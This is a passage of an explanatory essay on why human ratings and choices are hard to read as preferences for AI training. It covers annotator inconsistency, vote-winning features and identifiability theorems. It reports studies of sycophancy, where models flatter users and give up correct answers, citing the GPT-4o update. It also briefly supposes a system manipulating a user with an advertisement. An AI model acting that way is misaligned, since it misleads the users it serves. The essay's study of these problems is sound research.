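These 44 cases show that people sometimes contradict themselves, but not how often, because the researchers selected cases with different scores. Sorting the cases into types also relied on the researchers' judgement. They decided that nobody could plausibly have a preference about greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. But an annotator might have a preference about a cheerful greeting, finding it pleasant at first and irritating the third time.

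People may also have scored identical answers differently because of how PRISM presented them. Participants saw answers from up to four models at the start of a conversation, and after that two answers at a time from the model they had rated highest (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). A model can easily give the same answer twice to a short message. Someone who saw two identical answers side by side might rate one and neglect the other slider, in which case the different scores would reflect a fault in the task rather than a missing opinion. Four of the nine examples that Ghafouri and colleagues publish include a score of exactly 50, which would fit this explanation if sliders started in the middle.

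### Two requests about one reactor

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of seven pairs of similar requests. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons (36%).

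That figure overstates the inconsistency, because four of the seven pairs differed in ways that matter. For example, one request asked how a school records grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. In about 106 of the 240 comparisons, annotators had noticed a real difference and given a clearly higher score to the request that the researchers also coded as more harmful.

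In the other three pairs, which made the same request in different words, 16.7% of comparisons differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference that depended on surface wording. But the annotator may not have realised that the second request was dangerous. Boron slows a reactor by absorbing neutrons, and someone who doesn't know this may think maximising power is ordinary engineering. In that case the annotator wanted to prevent disasters both times, and only their belief about the danger differed. The remedy would be to explain the physics or ask an engineer rather than discard the annotator.

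Some of the data fit this reading. Large differences occurred in 24% of comparisons for the reactor pair and 22% for a pair about reverse-engineering software, but in only 5% for a pair about where Goldman Sachs executives went to college. Anyone can understand the college question, but people also rated both versions almost harmless, so their scores had little room to differ.

### Whether inconsistent annotators lean one way

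Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent ratings err more in one direction than the other, which limits how much averaging can correct them. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, measured how widely each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio of 1 means the ratings within a theme were no more alike than ratings picked at random. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and severity was −0.65.

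To see whether this mattered, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took a majority vote, counting any score above 50 as harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. According to their appendix, verdicts changed on 17 of the 150 requests when only the more consistent half voted and on 11 when only the less consistent half did, compared with panels drawn from everyone. The 18.6% appears to add the two together, since 17 out of 150 is 11.3%. Even 11% would matter to a developer deciding which requests a system should refuse.

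The consistent annotators may not be the better judges. Li and colleagues chose requests ranging from benign to plainly harmful, so someone who carefully distinguishes mild requests from serious ones will give more varied ratings within a theme. The upper limit of the scale could also produce some of the link between consistency and severity. Suppose one annotator rates three requests about child harm 95, 98 and 100, and another rates them 50, 75 and 100. They agree on the order, but the first looks more consistent partly because she has no room above 100. Comparing each person's ratings with her own other ratings only partly corrects for this, because she may reach the top of the scale mainly in the worst themes.

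Ghafouri and colleagues did not show that filtering the ratings makes a trained model better, and they describe this as an open question.

### Would a better model of noise be enough?

Some developers would reply that they already have tools for unreliable ratings. In the standard choice rule, b sets how closely choices follow rewards, and a developer can estimate a separate b for each annotator. An annotator who clicks at random gets a b near zero, so her choices have almost no effect on the reward model. Other terms can capture the influence of wording, position or a particular question.

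Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, and that if someone prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference. But they argue that the four types need different treatment, and that extra parameters don't determine which treatment to use. For example, developers should discard a non-attitude, but may need to rewrite the question if a preference depends on its wording. They add that the errors lean towards permissive judgements, which ordinary noise models handle badly. The ceiling effect weakens this last point, but the argument that the types need different treatment still holds.

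Suppose a richer model finds that bulleted lists raise an answer's rating by ten points. Those ten points could be subtracted as a distraction or kept because readers like lists, and the ratings would be the same in both cases. The model can estimate the effect of any feature someone thinks to include, but a person has to decide which effects are noise.

Consistent ratings can mislead too. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give an answer the same score every time, yet they would be rating different qualities. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret such words.

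Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) warn in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* against treating disagreement between annotators as error. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which fewer than a quarter of disagreements were purely mistakes. This is compatible with Ghafouri and colleagues' argument, which concerns people who disagree with themselves. But the finding does mean that asking an annotator the same question twice is a fairer test of her than comparing her answers with everyone else's. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings, at 50 cents each, adds only $250 to a budget of $5,000.

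### Which features win votes

Even perfectly consistent ratings would not show what people were responding to. Researchers usually guess that a feature, such as length or politeness, matters and test whether it predicts people's choices. Movva and colleagues built a tool that finds features without such a guess, and it produced the puzzling result about environmental sustainability.

The method first converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns 32 recurring kinds of difference, or features, of which about four apply to a typical pair. A language model compares five pairs in which one feature is large and describes that feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the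 results do not match the network's. Finally, they estimate how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

Predictions based on the features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a reward model's did, and the features' effects differed greatly between datasets. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two AI answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered that chance by 14 points. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. In PRISM, answers did worse if they asserted definite opinions and also if they declined to give any.

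People don't necessarily want these features for their own sake. Someone who wants an answer that suits the occasion might vote for a joke on Reddit and against one when she asks about her divorce. Movva and colleagues also caution that a feature may predict choices without causing them, though a reward model can still learn it. Averages also hide differences between people. In one dataset, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 percentage points, yet the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

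In the same dataset, some annotators had explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the features on which the two answers differed, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the rest. This shows that people mention real differences between the answers, but not that they know why they choose, because the tool identifies differences whether or not they affected the choice.

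Movva and colleagues also used the tool to change what a reward model learned. They found LMArena pairs in which voters had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, and reversed the labels on 1,000 of them. On a safety test where guessing would score 25%, a reward model trained on the altered votes scored 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for one trained on the original votes. The original votes may well have been sincere, since people who ask for toxic content probably want it. Reversing them was therefore more a decision that some wants should not count than a correction of measurement errors.

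### Approval of flattery

People may also approve of an answer because it praises or agrees with them. AI researchers call the tendency to give such answers sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that ChatGPT users can click after an answer. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it before the release seemed to like it. The thumbs ratings may therefore have measured people's immediate reactions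 quite accurately, but they were a poor measure of what people wanted from ChatGPT over weeks of use.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the problem to a bias that the reward model learns from comparisons. Even a small bias can grow during training. If annotators pick the answer that agrees with the user 55% of the time, the standard choice rule with b = 1 gives that answer a reward about 0.2 higher. Standard RLHF multiplies the original odds of an answer by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the model originally agreed half the time and β is 0.1, the odds of agreement rise from 1 to exp(2), or about 7.4, so the model would agree 88% of the time. A stronger penalty would reduce the effect.

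*PRISM-X* measured what happens when developers train on ratings from ordinary users. The researchers trained copies of an existing Llama model on the PRISM ratings from 2023. An AI model graded the resulting conversations and scored the trained versions half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. When the researchers held length and other traits constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. By that estimate, the added sycophancy accounts for about 1.1 of the 4 to 6 points by which participants preferred the trained versions. Participants rewarded specific, tailored content more than twice as strongly as sycophancy.

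Participants could have given these ratings without wanting flattery. Suppose a user is 80% sure of a historical claim and cares only about accuracy. She will think an answer that agrees with her is 80% likely to be right, so she will usually rate it above one that disagrees, even when she is mistaken. Another user may simply enjoy hearing that he is right. An observer could distinguish the two by telling them that the system agrees with whatever users say. The first user should then stop rating answers higher for agreeing with her, while the second might not mind.

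### Where sycophancy enters training

A model may learn sycophancy before it is trained on annotators' preferences, so a sycophantic model is not proof that annotators rewarded sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Its three tests covered giving up correct answers, echoing a user's opinions and protecting a user's self-image. After training on example answers but before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and left it unchanged or reduced it in the other five.

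One of the largest increases came after the preference stage, when the OLMo 3 model was trained on tasks whose answers a program can check. The share of its answers that echoed the user's opinion rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during that training. These results come from fairly small models and particular training data. AI models made most of the comparisons for Tülu 3, one of the three families, so its preference stage provides little evidence of what human approval would have taught.

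Part of the disagreement about where sycophancy comes from arises from grouping different behaviours together. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguish being influenced by a claim in a question from backing down when a user objects to an answer. They also measure how strongly a model favoured its answer beforehand. Suppose the correct answer leads a wrong one by 1 in log-odds in the original model and by 2 in the trained model, and a user's claim reduces each lead by 1.5. Only the original model changes its answer, although the claim influenced both equally. A researcher who counted changed answers would wrongly conclude that training had made the model less easily influenced.

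Yao and colleagues found that models deferred to claims before any training on example answers or preferences, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. But when a user objected without giving a reason, these original models largely kept their answers. Every model with later training abandoned correct answers more often than its original had. That training included example answers as well as preferences, so even this change cannot be attributed to annotators' approval alone.

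## Why behaviour alone does not settle what someone wants

Ratings are hard to interpret partly because people give them hastily and contradict themselves. But even an observer who knew exactly what a person would do in every possible situation would not know what she wants, because many combinations of wants, beliefs and habits of choice lead to the same behaviour.

### One call at poker

Alice is playing poker with Bob and must call or fold. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls.

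*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives two explanations for why Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he has the winning hand, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. She wants opposite outcomes in the two cases, but she calls in both because her beliefs about who will win also differ.

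Economists who infer preferences from purchases have the same difficulty. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argues that they should abandon revealed preference, and that the problem is especially clear in games. A player's choice depends on her beliefs as well as her preferences, so it reveals her preferences only to someone who knows her beliefs. For example, if Alice chooses to play and we know that she expects to win, we can conclude that she wants the money.

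Berneman argues in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* that choices would not reveal preferences even if we knew the person's beliefs, because belief and preference together are not sufficient for a choice. In a poker game, Alice might expect to lose, want to keep her money, and call anyway because she always calls with a full house.

One way to avoid the problem is to define a preference as a pattern in someone's choices, which leaves nothing hidden to infer. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) opposes a recent revival of this view and lists the argument from belief as one of the two most common objections to it. A friend who wanted to help Alice would still need to know whether to help her win or lose, and he couldn't learn that from her pattern of calling.

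Watching Alice play other hands would help. In a hand where she could see that Bob had nothing, she would call if she wanted money and fold if she wanted to flatter him. But this test assumes that Alice does whatever she thinks will get her what she wants, and the observer did not learn that from watching her.

### Solving for beliefs and desires together

The philosopher Donald Davidson studied an extreme version of this problem, in which an interpreter meets a speaker and knows neither her language nor her beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that the interpreter can't tell what her words mean without knowing what she believes, or what she believes without knowing what her words mean. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true by the interpreter's own standards.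 If she keeps making the same sound when a rabbit appears, the interpreter guesses that she is talking about rabbits, and revises the guess as she says more. The interpreter doesn't get the assumption of charity from the evidence, because interpreting the evidence requires it.

Davidson (2004) argues in *Problems of Rationality* that to make sense of another person, an interpreter has to fit that person's attitudes partly to the interpreter's own evaluations. In his view, this would make every interpretation subjective only if we had some other idea of what the person's beliefs and desires are really like, and he thinks we have none.

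In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) gives the interpreter much more to go on by supposing that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of each particle in his body. He asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, and proposes six principles, two of which bear directly on desire. Under the Rationalization Principle, we ascribe beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does. Under Lewis's version of charity, we ascribe to Karl the beliefs we would have formed from his evidence, and basic values like our own, with some allowance for differences in upbringing, such as whether he learned to like raw eel.

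Rationalization alone would allow both explanations of Alice's call, so we need charity to choose between them. If we would have judged Bob's hand by the odds, we should suppose that Alice did too and conclude that she wants the money. But an interpreter who would have trusted Bob's confidence should conclude the opposite. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise the general objection that if three people with different beliefs, desires and evidence each interpret someone charitably, they will interpret her differently.

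Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. A compulsive thief's desires may be so confused that no interpretation fits them well and several fit about equally. But he refused to accept that two different interpretations could both fit perfectly, and wrote that a proof of this would only show that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this a credo and had no argument that the missing constraints exist.

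Hattiangadi and Stefánsson found a case that tests it. Lewis hoped to use Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory to infer Karl's beliefs and desires from his choices. In Jeffrey's theory, even perfectly consistent preferences determine only the product of the probability someone assigns to a thing and the value she places on it. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example is a woman, Karla, who considers two prospects. Here are two interpretations of her, with invented numbers and a scale on which 0 is neutral.

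| Prospect | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow in London and a successful career | 20% likely, value 2 | 40% likely, value 1 |
| Snow in Copenhagen and a successful career | 25% likely, value 1 | 37.5% likely, value 0.67 |

The products are 0.4 and 0.25 on both interpretations, so on both Karla prefers the London prospect. If we adjust her other beliefs and values by the same formula, all her preferences are the same on both interpretations. But on the first she thinks the Copenhagen prospect is more likely, while on the second she thinks the London prospect is. A theorist can get a unique answer by assuming that whatever Karla considers, there is always something she would like more, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people are like this. They argue that the other available theories require either more consistency than ordinary people have or an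 interpreter who knows preferences that nobody could infer from physical facts.

Observers can also know exactly what an agent wants and still not know what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe an AI system that chooses between two treatments. It always picks the one it expects to score better, and it has learned exactly what each treatment does. Observers can see all of this and want to predict what it would choose for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models of the disease fit every observation but favour different treatments. Without the observations, the system's estimate of the first treatment's advantage could be anywhere between −1 and 1. The observations narrow this to between −0.4 and 0.8, but that range still includes values that favour either treatment, so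 the observers can't tell which one the system would choose.

### Three explanations of 65%

Choices depend on more than wants and beliefs about the options. Suppose annotators compare pairs of answers that differ only in length, and pick the longer one 65% of the time. Under the standard choice rule with b = 1, they want the longer answer more by the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(65/35) ≈ 0.62.

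Suppose the annotators may also have a bias towards the longer answer that does not come from wanting it, perhaps because they think their employer likes length. The want and the bias must then add up to 0.62, and there are infinitely many ways to divide that total between them.

| Want for length | Bias towards length | Would pick the longer answer | Would pick it without the bias | What to give them |
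|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0 | 65% | 65% | Longer answers |
| 0 | 0.62 | 65% | 50% | Answers of either length |
| −0.2 | 0.82 | 65% | 45% | Shorter answers |

A developer who collected a million such choices could estimate the total very precisely but would learn nothing more about how to divide it between want and bias. Statisticians can get an answer by assuming in advance how large wants and biases tend to be. If they assume that both vary equally around zero, their best estimate is that half of the 0.62 comes from the want. If they assume that wants have three times the variance of biases, the estimate rises to three quarters. They cannot use the choices to check either assumption, because the choices are equally probable however the total is divided.

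The fourth column suggests an experiment. The developer could tell annotators that the employer doesn't care about length and see whether the share falls to 50% or 45%. This would work if the message removed the bias and did nothing else, but an annotator might take it as a hint to prefer short answers, which would replace one bias with another. To interpret the result, the developer already needs some account of how annotators respond to such messages.

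The same choices could also come from annotators who dislike length and tend to choose whatever they want less. The choice rule multiplies the want by the reliability b, so if their want for length is −0.62 and b is −1, the product is again 0.62. The standard rule excludes this case by requiring b to be zero or more. Few people would object to this assumption, but the choices provide no evidence for it.

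### Any want is compatible with any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this. They assume the observer has complete knowledge of how the world works and of the person's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. The observer would therefore learn nothing from watching her further.

A person can be modelled as a pair, made up of a reward function and a planner. Her reward function gives each action in each situation a score from −1 to 1. Her planner is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all her rationality, biases and limitations. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces the policy she follows.

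Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. If Maria cycles to work every day, she might want to cycle, or she might long to drive but have a planner that makes her cycle regardless. The same argument works for any other want, so her behaviour does not rule out any reward function.

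This could lead anyone who acts on her behalf to serve her very badly. Regret is how much less a policy achieves than the best possible policy would, measured by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

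Suppose an assistant must order either fish or lamb for Maria, and her enjoyment of each lies between −1 and 1. If it orders fish when she hates fish (−1) and loves lamb (1), its regret is 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1, half the maximum, and no strategy guarantees less. This is a worst case, and an assistant that assumes people usually order what they like will mostly do much better. The theorem shows only that the assistant needs an assumption of this kind.

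The planner in the proof is absurd because its output doesn't depend on what Maria wants. Armstrong and Mindermann list three absurd pairs that are compatible with any policy, and a fourth that anyone can construct from a sensible pair.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Follows her actual policy whatever she wants | Zero for everything | She wants nothing, and her behaviour has no aim |
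| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants everything she does, including her slips |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |
| Does with any reward function what the sensible planner would do with its negative | The negative of the sensible reward function | She wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and is bad at getting it in exactly the way that makes her seem sensible |

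The fourth pair fits Maria's behaviour because the two reversals cancel out. If a sensible planner turns her wish to be healthy into her actual habits, the reversed planner turns a wish to be ill into the same habits.

The pair that an observer adopts matters even more when the observer can influence the person. Suppose a system uses a manipulative advertisement to get Maria to buy a watch. Under one pair compatible with her behaviour, she is still acting rationally and wants the watch. Under another, her wants have not changed and the advertisement has overridden her judgement. Both pairs predict the purchase, but a system that adopted the first would conclude that its advertisement had served her well.

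### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists often face rival theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares Einstein's general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push particles exactly as Einstein's equations predict. No observation could favour either theory, so the odds between them never change. The choice hardly matters in physics, because someone who believes in the angels will make the same predictions and build the same satellites. But it matters a great deal when we infer what someone wants, because two accounts that predict the same behaviour can recommend opposite ways of helping.

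One reader of the post illustrated this with coffee and heroin. An AI system might infer that a man doesn't really want his morning coffee and drinks it out of some weakness. It might equally infer that he wants heroin, because he would be happy if he tried it, and that he avoids it by mistake. Both inferences fit his behaviour if the system makes suitable assumptions about his irrationality.

Armstrong and Mindermann test whether simplicity would exclude the absurd pairs. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Suppose the shortest program for everything Maria would do is a million bits long. A program for any compatible pair needs only a few more lines, which apply the planner to the reward function, to produce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a million bits. A few extra lines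 can also turn the million-bit program into a program for any of the first three absurd pairs. If the extra lines take 100 bits in each direction, those pairs are within 200 bits of the simplest compatible pair.

This follows if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly, such as finding the largest item in a list. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible pair is considerably longer. People often favour simplicity by halving a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. If a sensible account of Maria were 10,000 bits longer than an absurd one, an observer who reasoned this way would be almost certain that an absurd one was right.

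Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the conjecture informally. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one study, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Someone who knows that this bias exists still can't say how large it is for a particular person and product. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, participants disagreed about which answer to a standard puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If a sensible account of Maria depends on such judgements, it contains information that is not in her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's last argument is that philosophers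 and economists have looked for a simple method for a very long time without finding one.

The conjecture could be false. Perhaps Maria behaves as she does because her brain contains something like goals and a way of pursuing them, and the shortest description of her behaviour mentions both. A sensible pair would then be about as short as the absurd ones. Simplicity would no longer favour the absurd pairs, but the observer still couldn't use it to pick out the sensible one.

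The reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture, because reversing the planner and the reward function changes their combined length by only a few bits. Yet if the reversal added even ten bits, the halving rule would make the sensible pair about a thousand times more probable than its opposite. But Armstrong and Mindermann's argument limits only the size of the difference and doesn't show which pair is shorter. The reversed pair might be shorter in a language whose built-in operation was to minimise costs.

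### The programming language

Simplicity in this sense always depends on a programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct account of Maria and every other account takes pages. Their claims therefore hold only for "reasonable" languages, in which the basic operations are short. But the inventor would already have to know the correct account to design the special language, so the language would only record that knowledge.

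The size of the constants is a fairer worry. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, published its peer reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). One reviewer of an earlier draft pointed out that if the basic operations take many bits, an enormous number of pairs would count as among the simplest. The reviewer also found the claims about the complexity of sensible accounts under-justified, but raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation. Another reviewer complained that the paper makes strong claims about people without testing any. That complaint applies to the conjecture but not to the first theorem, which needs no data about people because it holds for any policy.

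Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs does not exclude the planner that ignores wants, which is as fast as the policy itself, though it does seem to count against the planner that checks every possible action. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the first three absurd pairs but not mixtures of them, such as one in which Maria wants nothing on weekdays and wants everything she does at weekends.

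### Brains, evolution and other people's judgements

Some of these pairs differ in what they imply about what happens inside Maria's head, so an observer might look there. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two programs Alice could be running. One estimates from the cards whether she will win and calls if she probably will. The other estimates this from Bob's behaviour and calls if she probably won't. Anyone who could read Alice's program would see at once whether she wanted money.

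Reading them is easy because a programmer has labelled the parts, but in a brain someone has to work out which activity represents the chance of winning, and whether Alice is pursuing or avoiding that outcome. Neuroscientists can gather a great deal of evidence about this, for example that a signal rises when Alice expects to win and makes her more likely to call. To describe that signal as a want, they also need a view about what role a state must play to count as one.

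Lewis held that the ordinary principles about how beliefs and desires lead to action also define what beliefs and desires are. On his account, a state that always made Maria avoid health would not be a desire for health. The Rationalization Principle therefore excludes a Maria who always does what she least wants, and one whose wants have no influence on what she does. It excludes them because of what the word "want" means, not because of anything she did.

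Rationalization cannot rule out the hypothesis that Maria wants everything she does, since no other account gives her better reasons for her behaviour. To exclude it, the interpreter has to say that some of what Maria does is a mistake. Charity allows this by assuming that she shares our basic values. If she books a flight for the wrong day, we suppose that she wants to arrive on time, as we would, and not that she wanted to waste the ticket. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone cannot establish them.

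Natural selection would not eliminate the reversed Maria for wanting to starve, because she eats exactly as much as the sensible one. It affects creatures through what they do, so it cannot favour one of two accounts that describe the same behaviour. It could favour one of two brains if the other needed more energy or broke down more often, but that would again be evidence about mechanisms.

We may learn more about biases from evolution. Some researchers explain biases as good ways to use limited time and memory in the environments where people evolved. A successful theory of this kind would show which planners to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann think such a theory would be extremely difficult to work out in practice. They also object that it assumes people want roughly what evolution favours, namely leaving descendants, which is plainly false of anyone who uses contraception.

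When a guest reaches for the salt and knocks over a glass, everyone at the table agrees that he wanted the salt. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that since the theorem applies to human observers too, people who agree must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. An AI developer could try to learn these assumptions by recording what people say about one another's mistakes. That would give the developer a good description of how people interpret each other. But having an AI system treat those judgments as correct is itself a normative assumption, and the developer would still have to decide whose judgments to use.

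### A biased user who looks unbiased

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the world but not the planner, meaning how the person makes choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, October 2026) studies an observer who knows how a person makes choices but does not know the world, or whether she perceives it accurately.

Suppose Nina takes one of two allergy tablets each day. The first works on 80% of days and the second on 40%, but she can learn this only by trying them. Each day, she randomly draws a success rate for each tablet that is plausible given her experience so far, and takes the tablet with the higher draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, leads her to take the better-looking tablet most of the time while occasionally testing the other. An observer sees only which tablet she takes, not whether it works or how she feels.

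Nina is also biased. When a tablet works, she records a success with probability u = 0.9, and when it fails, she mistakenly records a success with probability v = 0.3. If a tablet really works at rate μ, she will record successes at the rate

uμ + v(1 − μ)

This is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78 for the first tablet and 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54 for the second.

A second hypothetical user, Olga, perceives everything accurately, but her two tablets work on 78% and 54% of days. On the first day, she and Nina have the same expectations and so the same chance of taking each tablet. Whichever they take, they have the same chance of recording a success. The experience they bring to the second day therefore follows the same probabilities, and so does their next choice. Repeating this step for every later day gives Biechy and colleagues' theorem that the two women's sequences of choices have exactly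 the same probabilities, however long the observer watches. An observer who starts out thinking that the user is equally likely to be Nina or Olga will still think so after watching her choices for ten years.

Biechy and colleagues checked this in simulations, where trained classifiers identified the biased user about 50% of the time, even from records of up to 800 choices. An observer who knew how well the tablets really work could tell whether a user was biased by checking whether they were learning the right rates.

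The harm the confusion does depends on u and v. The difference between the two recorded rates is the true difference multiplied by u − v. For Nina that is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the better tablet still looks better, though by less, and a system that copied her eventual favourite would usually do well. If u were 0.3 and v 0.8, she would record successes on 40% of days with the better tablet and 60% with the worse one. She would come to favour the worse tablet, and a system that trusted her choices would keep supplying it. If u and v were equal, the tablets would look the same to her and her choices would not indicate which is better.

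### What forced failures can detect

Nina's bias is static because her beliefs don't affect how she misperceives. Biechy and colleagues model confirmation bias, which does depend on beliefs, with a user who always recognises a success but increasingly mistakes failures for successes as she becomes confident in an option. Such a user has some chance of settling permanently on a worse option. After 1,000 rounds of one simulation, the shortfall from always choosing the best option was 17 times as large for users with this bias as for unbiased users.

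The researchers propose to detect this bias by deliberately making an option fail. Suppose a user's experience with a tablet is equivalent to 5 successes and 1 failure, so she expects it to work about 83% of the time. The observer then makes it fail 16 times in a row. An unbiased user now has 5 successes in 22 and expects it to work 23% of the time, so she will probably switch. A user with strong confirmation bias may perceive all 16 failures as successes. She then has 21 successes in 22, expects the tablet to work 95% of the time, and keeps taking it.

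In simulations that started from this level of confidence, an observer could correctly identify the type of about 95% of users after 16 forced failures. A gentler version makes the option fail only when the user chooses it herself. This version took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced fewer than ten forced failures on average because most of them soon switched.

The same test can be useless against a static bias. If v is 0, the user overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success. She records each forced failure as a failure, as an unbiased user would, and Biechy and colleagues prove that the two users remain indistinguishable.

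| The user's bias | Watching her choices | Forcing failures |
|---|---|---|
| Static; never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0) | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |
| Static; sometimes mistakes a failure for a success (v above 0) | Cannot detect it | Breaks the tie, but nobody has shown how well it works |
| Confirmation bias that grows with confidence | Unknown | Detects it, if she is already confident enough in the option |

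Nina belongs in the second row. After 20 forced failures, she would have recorded about six successes and Olga none, so Nina would be more likely to take the tablet again. An observer could in principle find this difference.

Nobody should run this test on people who take real medicine, and Biechy and colleagues say that researchers should never fabricate outcomes. They suggest low-stakes studies with people who have agreed to take part. They also expect that users would lose patience long before the sixteenth failure. Because their users were simulated, the study cannot show whether real people misperceive failures in this way.

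Even a successful test distinguishes only between the kinds of user the researchers thought to include. Someone who still takes the tablet after 16 failures may be explaining the failures away, but she may also trust her doctor, like the taste, or suspect that somebody is tampering with the packet.

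## Inferring wants from an assumed model of the person

Behaviour alone does not settle whether Alice, the poker player with a full house, wants money or wants Bob to win. An observer can get further by assuming how she makes decisions. Suppose we assume that she judges her chances by the cards and usually does what serves her aim. If she wants money, she will call about 95% of the time. If she wants Bob to win, she will expect to beat him and fold, so she will call only by mistake, perhaps 10% of the time. Bayes' rule turns these probabilities around:

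P(want given behaviour) = P(behaviour given want) × P(want) / P(behaviour)

If the two wants seemed equally likely beforehand, her call raises the probability that she wants money to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. But if we assume that she judges her chances by Bob's confidence, the two likelihoods swap, and the same call lowers that probability to about 10%.

Researchers have built several methods this way, and each one can find only the wants, beliefs and mistakes that its assumption allows for.

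### Drivers who usually take good routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tracked 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks to learn what drivers care about in a route. They described each route by 22 counts, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. A route's reward, R, is a weighted sum of these counts. They assumed that drivers choose among the routes to their destination by the rule

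P(route) = exp(R(route)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all the routes considered. This is Boltzmann rationality with a whole route as the option.

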